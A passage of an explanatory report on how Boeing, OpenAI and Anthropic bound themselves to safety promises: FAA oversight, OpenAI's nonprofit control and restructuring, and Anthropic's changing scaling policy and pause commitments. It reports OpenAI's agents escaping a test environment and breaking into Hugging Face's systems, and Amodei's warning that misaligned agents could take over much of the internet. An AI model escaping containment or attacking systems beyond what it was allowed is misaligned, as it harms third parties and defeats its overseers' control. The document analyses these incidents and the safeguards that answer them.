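The production cap's effect on quality is uncertain. In an FAA audit in early 2024, Boeing reportedly failed 33 of 89 checks on its production process. The FAA later tied increases in output to measures such as hours of rework and shortages of parts. Its decision to raise the cap suggests that these measures had improved, but Boeing had also changed its chief executive and faced more inspections, which may have contributed.

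The FAA has reasons to be lenient, since it still relies on Boeing's staff for much of its work. In September 2025 it proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for hundreds of quality violations and for interfering with safety officials' independence. Boeing took in about that much revenue every 25 minutes in 2024. The FAA alleged that one Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA powers to approve a MAX that did not meet standards, so that the company could deliver it on schedule. Later that month, the FAA gave Boeing back some of the power to issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX, which it had taken away in 2019. Boeing's staff and the FAA's inspectors would issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

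## OpenAI and control by a charity

Boeing's promises had enforcers outside the company, whereas OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, tried to bind itself by putting a charity in charge of its business. In November 2023 the charity's board used its strongest power and dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he was back within five days. Two years later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure on terms that preserved part of the charity's control.

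### The original devices

Altman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit corporation, which has no shareholders to demand profits. Altman said in 2017 that OpenAI was a nonprofit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. Its articles of incorporation commit it to ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity, and not to pursuing "the private gain of any person", according to *An Open Letter* by Not For Private Gain, a group that opposed the later restructuring. OpenAI defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work.

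A public official also enforces a charity's purpose. OpenAI is incorporated in Delaware, where the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity" in *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI made an unusual commitment to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. OpenAI's leaders feared that developers would otherwise race through the last stage of development without time for safety precautions.

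The Charter is more specific than DuPont's pledge, but OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and shares its values. It can also avoid the promise by concluding that it is ahead. Altman said in August 2026 that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he is right, a rival may also be close enough for the promise to apply.

By 2019 OpenAI needed far more money for computing power, so it set up a for-profit subsidiary under the nonprofit's control. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Most commitment devices penalise breaking a promise, whereas this cap reduced the reward for breaking one. But the cap made no difference unless OpenAI became enormously successful, so it did little to relieve ordinary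 commercial pressure.

The last of the four devices was the nonprofit board's authority over the subsidiary. The directors chose their own successors and could dismiss the chief executive without asking investors. Only this device allowed somebody to stop a particular decision.

### November 2023

On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with the board. They did not accuse him of breaking a safety promise, so the episode tested the board's power more than any particular commitment.

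Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who followed him. More than 700 of roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed it even though he had voted for the dismissal. Investors considered suing. By the following Tuesday night the directors had agreed to take Altman back, and two of those who had dismissed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

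| | Legal power over the chief executive | Practical power |
|---|---|---|
| **Nonprofit board** | Could dismiss him | Could not make the staff stay |
| **Staff** | None | Could leave almost all at once |
| **Microsoft** | None | Could hire the staff, and supplied OpenAI's computing power |
| **Other investors** | None | Could call off a planned purchase of employees' shares |

The directors could legally have refused to give way. According to the staff, the directors had told executives that destroying the company could be consistent with its mission. But if they had refused, the board would probably have lost control of the work, because the staff would have continued it at Microsoft, where no charity would have had any say.

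The planned share purchase valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, so many employees stood to lose money if the company collapsed. Their motives for supporting Altman remain disputed. According to a summary of *What OpenAI Told California's Attorney General*, the company said employees were motivated by belief in the mission, while former staff pointed to money and to distrust inside the company.

OpenAI's new board hired a law firm to investigate Altman's dismissal. In March 2024 the board reported that the dismissal had resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. He then rejoined the board. Even if the old directors had misjudged him, the episode showed that a board could not remove a chief executive whom the staff and the main investor were determined to keep.

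### The promise of computing power

In July 2023, four months before the crisis, OpenAI made a promise that was easier to measure. It pledged that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had secured to date to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. A new team led by Sutskever and his colleague Jan Leike would do the work.

The pledge specified a percentage, a purpose and a period, but not how much computing power 20% came to, when the team would receive it or who would check that it did. Because the 20% applied only to computing power secured by July 2023, the team's share of the total would shrink as OpenAI acquired more. If OpenAI had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 by 2027, the pledge would cover 20 units, or 2% of the total.

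Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024, and OpenAI broke up the team. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products". Fortune then reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

Altman replied to Leike that OpenAI had much more to do and was committed to doing it. That August he described the pledge as at least 20% of computing resources for safety work across the whole company, a looser promise because work on the safety of existing products could now count. More than three of the original four years remained when Leike complained publicly about resources, so the reports did not prove that OpenAI would miss the total. But the team that the pledge was meant for no longer existed,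 and no outsider had the power to make OpenAI account for the pledge.

### The case for raising more money

OpenAI's main reason for changing its structure was that a pure nonprofit could not have paid for the mission. Musk gave it $38 million in its early years, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). In March 2026, OpenAI raised $122 billion, more than 3,000 times as much. The company argued in December 2024 that large investors wanted ordinary shares with fewer unusual restrictions. In a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) maintained that it "is and will remain fully compliant" with its legal obligations.

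Donations on that scale were never likely, so the argument for a for-profit subsidiary is strong. The argument for removing the cap is weaker, because OpenAI had already raised billions from Microsoft with the cap in place. OpenAI had also agreed to a funding round, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, that could shrink from $40 billion to $20 billion if it did not restructure by the end of 2025. Like Boeing's promised discount to Southwest, these terms were a commitment device that pushed the company away from caution.

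Critics also dispute what the mission requires. Not For Private Gain (2026) argues that OpenAI's purpose is to make sure AGI benefits humanity, whoever builds it. On that view, a charity with much less money could still do useful work. The Charter, by contrast, says OpenAI must be at the forefront of AI to influence how the technology affects society.

### What the restructuring changed

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to end the nonprofit's control of the company and leave the nonprofit to run charitable projects in areas such as health and education. The attorneys general of Delaware and California objected, and in May 2025 the company agreed to keep the nonprofit in charge. It completed a revised restructuring on 28 October 2025.

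The business became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public purpose. Normally only shareholders can sue such a company for neglecting that purpose. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control through a special class of voting shares called Class N. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) compares the old and new arrangements.

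| | 2019 to 2025 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **When the mission outranks profit** | Always | On safety and security |
| **The nonprofit's control** | Managed the business | Appoints and can remove directors; can halt releases |
| **Investors' returns** | Capped | No cap |
| **The nonprofit's financial share** | Reportedly about 2%, plus everything above the caps | 26% at first, plus a warrant |
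| **AGI, if OpenAI builds it** | The nonprofit would govern it | No special rights |

The Foundation's 26% stake was worth about $130 billion at the time. The warrant will give it more shares if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years, but OpenAI has not disclosed how many.

Whether the Foundation gained or lost money depends on how successful OpenAI becomes. The old caps are not public, but suppose they added up to $1 trillion. If OpenAI eventually paid out $500 billion, the Foundation would have received about $10 billion under the old structure and would get $130 billion under the new one. If OpenAI paid out $10 trillion, the Foundation would have received at least $9 trillion before, but would now get $2.6 trillion plus whatever the warrant adds. The Foundation therefore gave up the most in the extreme case that the caps were designed for. The warrant may also give it a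 reason to prefer speed to caution.

### The conditions

The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) sets out what OpenAI agreed to in return for the state not objecting. Three conditions matter most for safety.

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission and ignore shareholders' financial interests.
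- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if a model passes the company's own risk thresholds.

The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but may attend its meetings. Within a year, a second director also had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The company must report publicly on its mission at least annually, and its senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.

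Unlike Boeing's agreement with prosecutors, the memorandum does not expire. It can end only if both parties agree, and a San Francisco court hears any dispute. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, said the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose.

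The agreement still leaves ways to avoid its commitments. The Foundation's board can give up its Class N shares. It must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, but the memorandum gives him no veto, so he would have to go to court to block the change. Shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The memorandum does not define "safety and security", the only area in which the mission must come first.

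The Charter survived too, since the company agreed to publish it as the principles it will follow. But the Charter's promise to stop competing with a rival and assist it is not in the company's certificate of incorporation, and *Not For Private Gain* concludes that the promise does not legally bind the company.

### Compliance after a year

The best evidence that the conditions have some effect comes from Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee. He testified in May 2026 that the committee had formally requested delays to models twice and had delayed others by asking for more information. He said nobody at the company had resisted. The public does not know which models he meant, how long the delays lasted or what they cost the company, so it cannot tell whether the committee has ever overruled the company on something the company badly wanted.

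OpenAI faced a more serious test in July 2026, when it disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Not For Private Gain reports that around 700 AI agents took part. OpenAI's staff had noticed suspicious activity in June but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and the company resumed testing three days later.

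A veto over releases could not have prevented the attack, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee's wider power to require safety measures might have, but nobody outside OpenAI knows whether the company told the committee about the warning signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation. In August the company paused some training and testing of its next model, Astra, until it could meet stricter security standards. That precaution was costly, but it came after the attack.

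The committee consists of part-time directors, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had its own staff. At the same trial, Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization" and said the company was the part of OpenAI that ensured safety. This fairly describes who does the research, but the memorandum also makes the nonprofit responsible for checking it.

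On 9 September 2026, seven weeks before the deadline, OpenAI appointed Paul Christiano to the Foundation's board but not the company's. Christiano is a prominent AI safety researcher who once led a team at OpenAI. His appointment met the condition requiring a second separate director, but the other nine of the Foundation's 11 directors still sit on both boards. Those nine would hold most of the votes if the Foundation had to decide whether to remove the company's directors, including themselves.

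The *OpenAI Report Card*, an advocacy website that grades the company, says that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also alleges self-dealing over a $20 billion contract with Cerebras, a chipmaker in which it says Altman and another director hold shares. Its complaint about overlapping boards is really a criticism of the attorneys general, who asked for only two separate directors. Its claim that OpenAI removed safety from its mission should also be treated with caution, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and Not For Private Gain found no public change to it since the restructuring.

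Not For Private Gain also opposed the restructuring, but its review of 20 conditions is more measured. The review, completed just before Christiano's appointment, judged that OpenAI was meeting five conditions and presumed it was meeting another eight. It listed potential breaches of three requirements: to put the mission first on safety, to give the nonprofit enough resources, and to have a majority of independent directors. The remaining four conditions were partly met, uncertain or not yet due. Much of the uncertainty is because the relevant contracts and meetings are private.

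The attorneys general can demand information that campaigners cannot. California's office has said it is investigating the Hugging Face attack, but neither state has gone to court to enforce the conditions.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce the original promise himself by suing OpenAI, Altman and its president, Greg Brockman, in 2024. He claimed that they had broken a charitable trust and enriched themselves by turning the nonprofit into a commercial business. He wanted the court to reverse the restructuring and direct $150 billion in damages to charity. OpenAI replied that it had never promised to remain a nonprofit forever, and that Musk had sued because he could not control the company.

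In May 2026, after a three-week trial and two hours of deliberation, the jury found that Musk had sued too late. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the time limit was three years. The jury's finding was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, though the judge said that substantial evidence supported the finding.

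The court therefore never decided whether the founders' early exchanges with Musk had created a charitable trust, or whether OpenAI had broken one. The verdict neither clears OpenAI nor supports Musk's account. It shows a weakness in relying on donors to enforce a promise. When an organisation moves away from its founding purpose over several years, a donor who waits to see how far it will go may lose the right to sue.

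### The stock market listing

OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing but had not decided on the timing (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). Days later, 42 state attorneys general were investigating the company over user safety, data and child protection, according to *42 state AGs probe OpenAI days after IPO filing* (Stan, 2026).

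In September Altman ruled out a listing in 2026. *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year* (Ma, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company had a lot to do on safety and alignment. Money may also have contributed to the delay. *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by 1 December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had cut a private fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors had shown less interest than it hoped.

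A stock market listing would not in itself end the Foundation's control. Aguilar and Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell its entire financial stake and still choose the board through its Class N shares. The two campaigners see this as a risk that OpenAI should disclose to investors, but it is a strength for the mission because raising more money cannot dilute the Foundation's vote.

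The law professor Maroussia Lévesque doubts that such structures change much. Her report *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), written for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, compares OpenAI with Google, an ordinary corporation, and Anthropic, which has a trust alongside its public benefit corporation. She argues that AI costs so much to develop that all three companies ultimately resolve conflicts in favour of financial interests. OpenAI's removal of the profit cap fits her argument well, but the delays that Kolter described are harder to reconcile with it, unless they cost the company very little.

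A listing would also change who has practical power. In 2023 employees and Microsoft forced the board to back down within days. Public shareholders could not appoint directors, but they could sell their shares. A falling price would reduce the value of employees' holdings and make it harder to raise money. A safety committee that halted an important release would face pressure from many more people, including most of the staff whose cooperation it needs.

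## Anthropic's promise to pause

OpenAI's structure determined who could stop the company but gave less guidance on when they should. Its rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began with the question of when to stop. In September 2023 it published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which listed dangers that would oblige it to hold a model back. The policy was an early frontier safety framework, a document in which an AI company explains how it will assess and limit severe risks from its most capable models. Anthropic withdrew the policy's central promise in February 2026, but nine months later it still chose to delay training a model.

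### How the promise worked

The policy was a set of if-then commitments. If a model became able to help someone produce a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards against misuse of the model and against theft of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anthropic grouped the safeguards into AI Safety Levels, with ASL-2 for the models of the time and ASL-3 for more dangerous ones. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had deliberately left ASL-4 and above largely undefined until it knew more about the models that would need them.

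The promise to pause followed from this design. If Anthropic learned to build a dangerous model before its safeguards were ready, it could comply only by waiting. In the 2023 text, the company accepted this and promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still described the arrangement as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

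Anthropic's thresholds were more specific than the condition in DuPont's pledge, but Anthropic also judged for itself whether a model had reached one. Its board had to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outside trustees who choose some of the directors, before amending the policy, but did not need the trustees' agreement. The policy gave no outsider the power to penalise a breach. Breaking the promise would mainly have damaged Anthropic's reputation, particularly among staff who had joined because of its stance on safety.

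The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. The second version, of October 2024, had a much wider exception. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer endangered the world by passing a threshold without equivalent safeguards, or being about to, because Anthropic's own models would then add little to the risk. It promised that if it did this, it would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

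An ordinary competitor could now trigger the exception, and Anthropic would decide whether one had done so. In the two-firm model, a clause like this does harm if the rival was going to go ahead anyway.

The 2024 rewrite also made the thresholds less mechanical. Anthropic replaced tests specified in advance with a duty to argue that its models were far enough from each threshold. It extended the maximum interval between evaluations from three months to six. It also decided that a model's ability to copy itself and survive without human help would prompt further study rather than automatically trigger stricter safeguards.

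Anthropic wrote in its log of updates that it made these changes because fixed tests became outdated and frequent deadlines led to rushed work. It also admitted four shortfalls in the first year, including a round of tests that finished three days late, and judged that none had made its models meaningfully less safe. One lesson it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

### The edits of spring 2025

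Anthropic first activated its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had not established that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, but it could no longer rule this out, so its if-then commitment led it to adopt the stricter protections as a precaution. They included classifiers, programs that screen what users ask and what the model answers.

Eight days earlier, Anthropic had made the security standard easier to meet. The standard already did not require the company to defend its weights against "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The change extended this exemption to any sophisticated insider and any insider compromised by a state.

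Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of people getting around the model's safeguards, and that theft by a few employees would hardly affect this danger. That is plausible for the threat it had in mind. But Anthropic relaxed the standard a week before it had to meet it, which gives people reason to suspect that it would otherwise have failed, and the public has no way to check.

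In March Anthropic had also dropped a commitment to define the evaluations for each safety level by the time it developed models at the level below. Under the old rule, it would have had to define the ASL-4 tests by the time it developed ASL-3 models. Anthropic said dangerous capabilities did not come in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

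### Version 3.0

On 10 February 2026 Anthropic concluded that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, could not yet fully automate the work of a junior AI researcher, one of the thresholds in its policy. It added that this ability was becoming hard to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

The new version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks every leading developer should take.

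| If models can... | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| **Help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons** | Keep ASL-3 protections or better | Show that individuals and small teams are not much likelier to cause a catastrophe |
| **Help expert teams make far deadlier weapons** | Extend protections of that strength to more uses; advise policymakers | Show the same for well-resourced groups, probably with much stronger security |
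| **Sabotage work that people rely on them for** | Publish the models' capabilities, the monitoring and the level of risk | Show that the models will not make a later catastrophe much more likely |
| **Dramatically speed up AI research** | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical development work, test the models' behaviour and publish reports with outside review | Show that neither foreign states, the company's own insiders nor the models are likely to cause a catastrophe |

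Under its old policy, Anthropic promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level or stop. In the new policy, Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It expects to meet them for the basic weapons threat and for sabotage, but does not guarantee it.

Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. Anthropic must then wait until it can show that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when there is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a good case for its safety. Anthropic must then wait until it matches them.

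Neither promise applies in a close race with even one careless rival. The second resembles the conditional promise in the two-firm model. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in, and it has no mechanism to convince competitors that it would wait.

Two kinds of public document partly replace the old promise. One, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, lists goals that Anthropic calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared" and grades itself against. One goal was for Anthropic to find more ways around its biological-weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that Anthropic met this goal on 6 October 2026, almost three months early.

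Risk Reports, due every three to six months, describe the models' capabilities, the safeguards and the remaining danger, and explain why Anthropic thinks the benefits justify it. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve them. If the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that rivals already pose similar risks, the board and the trust must now approve it too. The 2024 escape clause was based on the same argument. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

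### The argument for giving up the pause

Holden Karnofsky, who worked on the new policy at Anthropic, defended it by arguing that a company that pauses alone gives the lead to less careful rivals, that the old thresholds discouraged Anthropic from declaring them met, and that the regulation it had hoped for did not arrive. The company's own explanation overlaps with much of his.

Anthropic argues that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It says it would also lose the ability to study the most advanced models and to influence how others build them. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this influence a "race to the top", in which responsible practices attract recruits and customers, and competitors then copy those practices.

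In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) replies that a company racing to stay in front also makes its rivals race. He notes that Amodei admits setting an example still works from second place, though less powerfully. Anthropic also had strong competitors when it made the promise in 2023, so their existence was not new information. The argument from competition is persuasive against a pause of several years but much weaker against one of a few weeks, which Anthropic later found it could manage.

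Like other if-then commitments, Anthropic's promise gives the company a reason not to declare a threshold met if doing so would stop its work. In its published explanation, Anthropic puts more weight on the poor science of measuring risk. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it cannot show that the risk is low, but passing does not prove that the risk is high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

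Anthropic faced a real difficulty, but it could have let an outsider decide or counted an unclear result as crossing the threshold. It had voluntarily done the latter in May 2025, which improved its safeguards. Removing the consequence makes an honest finding easier, but also makes the finding matter less.

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would help persuade governments to impose similar safeguards on all developers. California, New York and the European Union began to require developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk, which Anthropic counts as a success, but US federal policy moved towards competitiveness and growth. A single company may also be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organisation RAND judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible".

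Yet Anthropic also wrote in 2026 that it had recognised from the start that it could probably not meet some later requirements alone. If so, in 2023 it made a promise that it expected to need governments' help to keep, but did not make the promise conditional on that help. An escape clause stating this condition would have made the promise more accurate, though less impressive.

Mowshowitz and Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, objected that Anthropic's staff had described the old policy as binding. In October 2023, for instance, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger argued in an essay that such policies were "pauses done right". Anyone who had taken a job at the company or decided that a law was less urgent because of such assurances could not undo that decision in 2026. Kydland and Prescott argued against discretion because of the same problem.

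GovAI, which researches AI governance, gave version 3.0 a mixed verdict, and the text gives grounds for both praise and criticism. Anthropic could have kept its promise in name by defining ASL-4 so loosely that it was easy to meet. Instead, it openly withdrew the commitment and agreed to publish much more about its risks. But publication does not give outsiders any power to stop the dangers it reveals.

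### The version in force

Anthropic amended the new policy four times in less than five months.

- **Version 3.1 (2 April 2026)** clarified the threshold for AI research and stated that Anthropic remained free to pause even when the policy did not require it.
- **Version 3.2 (29 April)** let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and gave it a say over who conducts them.
- **Version 3.3 (26 May)** redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.
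- **Version 3.4 (8 July)** redefined the research threshold again and reduced the number of staff entitled to see complete Risk Reports. At least 200 employees must see them, instead of everyone with ordinary clearance.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is still in force, according to the policy page Anthropic updated on 2 December 2026. Its research threshold is crossed if the models could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double its earlier rate, plausibly in large part because of automation.

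Doubling the rate means two years of progress in one. If bigger computers and better methods normally make training nine times more effective in a year, the doubled rate would make it 81 times more effective. The July edit also excluded the case in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles slow it down by as much. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to detect runaway acceleration, which would not be happening in that case. The change is reasonable, but it made the threshold harder to cross as the company was getting close to it.

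### METR's findings

The nonprofit METR, which tests advanced AI models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a team equal to two and a half full-time staff that held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power and staffing. METR took no payment from Anthropic, apart from free use of its models.

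METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its central estimate was 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI itself.

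Anthropic's threshold of two falls well inside that interval. This supports the company's complaint that capability thresholds are hard to apply. It also means that whoever judges whether the threshold has been crossed can defend either answer, so it matters a great deal who makes that judgement.

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the confidential version was less certain. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, but added that the overall speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated from the same report that one leading indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better.

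METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The disagreement was therefore about whether Anthropic should have declared the threshold met, as one would expect from Karnofsky's second argument. The replacement policy had made it less burdensome to declare a threshold met, but had not removed the temptation to stay just below it.

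On 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic said in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

Under the 2025 policy, a similar finding would have required stronger safeguards. Without them, Anthropic would have had to stop training or releasing such models unless it used its clause about rivals. Version 3.4 requires Anthropic to carry out its own plan and submit heavily redacted Risk Reports for outside review. It requires a delay only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its competitors are demonstrably careful.

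### Outside evaluators inside the company

Two months before that filing, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had called for the industry to slow down. One reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was that the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents had shown what a group of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that a more capable group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, and acknowledged that Anthropic had had similar, less severe incidents.

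Amodei thought a pause would have achieved little in 2023, because the models were too weak to reveal much about the dangers of later ones. He believed there was now plenty to study, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He wanted democratic countries to coordinate first among themselves and then, as far as possible, with authoritarian governments. Anthropic would take one step alone, by giving outside evaluators lasting access to the company, much like an employee's. The evaluators would check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices, report incidents and help assess its models and training methods. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

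By the end of November Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators, and a White House accord had encouraged other companies to do the same. A bank supervisor works for a regulator with legal powers over the bank, whereas Amodei's evaluators can expose a broken promise but cannot stop a training run.

METR's review, which began before the September promise, also shows how a company can limit what the public learns. METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems and unreleased models, and Anthropic could remove any non-public information from what METR published. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That is a serious reason, since publishing the evidence might have worsened the race.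 METR could still tell readers that Anthropic had removed material and whether METR's findings depended on it.

### The steps of 30 November

On 30 November 2026, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced several further measures in his second essay. *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) lists the main ones.

- Anthropic put off the start of training for its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. It will wait longer if it is not satisfied by then.
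- For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving future ones.
- It stopped releasing new frontier models to the general public until its safeguards against misuse improve.
- It is moving more than 100 technical staff to safety and security work, on top of dozens who had already moved.

Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He presented the steps as voluntary, and no safety incident had prompted the delay. Investors did not seem alarmed. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the shares rose 15.9% that day, though other news may have contributed.

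The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the 14-day wait would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four (Eli Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). These are median estimates from a model with wide uncertainty, and they assume that Anthropic keeps the wait in place throughout the period when AI is rapidly speeding up its own development. The six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

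The shorter wait has a larger effect than the delay to training because it would apply to every new model, and each model helps to build the next. The delay to training happens only once, and Anthropic's researchers keep working in the meantime. Amodei and Lifland may both be right, because falling six weeks behind a rival can be expensive even if it barely changes when dangerous AI arrives.

Amodei also asked Congress to require an industry-wide wait of 60 to 90 days, at least four times as long as the 14 days he adopted. Lifland's group estimates that this would postpone full automation of AI research by about two months. The longer wait fits Anthropic's view that it can do more if its competitors must do the same. Lifland considers even this wait insufficient. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and seek an international agreement, whereas Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible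 and undesirable".

Anthropic could reverse most of these commitments without anyone else's consent.

| Commitment | Could Anthropic reverse it alone? |
|---|---|
| **Responsible Scaling Policy** | Yes, by a board vote after consulting the trust, but it has promised to publish any change |
| **Embedded evaluators** | Probably, since Anthropic volunteered, though they could make a withdrawal public |
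| **14-day wait** | Yes; Amodei calls it an experiment that may grow longer |
| **Six-week training delay** | Yes, until January, but it cannot recover the weeks already lost |
| **Halt to general releases** | Yes; Anthropic decides when its safeguards are good enough |

The training delay differs from the rest because Anthropic is already making a sacrifice for it. That makes it better evidence of the company's present intentions than a promise would be, but it does not bind a future chief executive. Amodei wrote that he hoped to formalise the new steps over time. He also wrote in the same essay that Anthropic believes it can build AI safely and would stop if it "ever came to believe differently". The 2023 policy tied a pause to thresholds that outsiders could at least read and argue about, whereas the promise to stop depends on what the company's leaders believe.

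## Anthropic's trust and its stock market listing

Anthropic's board can amend the scaling policy, so how firm the policy is depends on the directors and who chooses them. Since February 2026 the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with no financial stake in the company, has had the right to elect four of the seven directors. That November Anthropic sold shares to the public and gave its seven founders a majority of the votes on most other matters.

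### Handing power to people without shares

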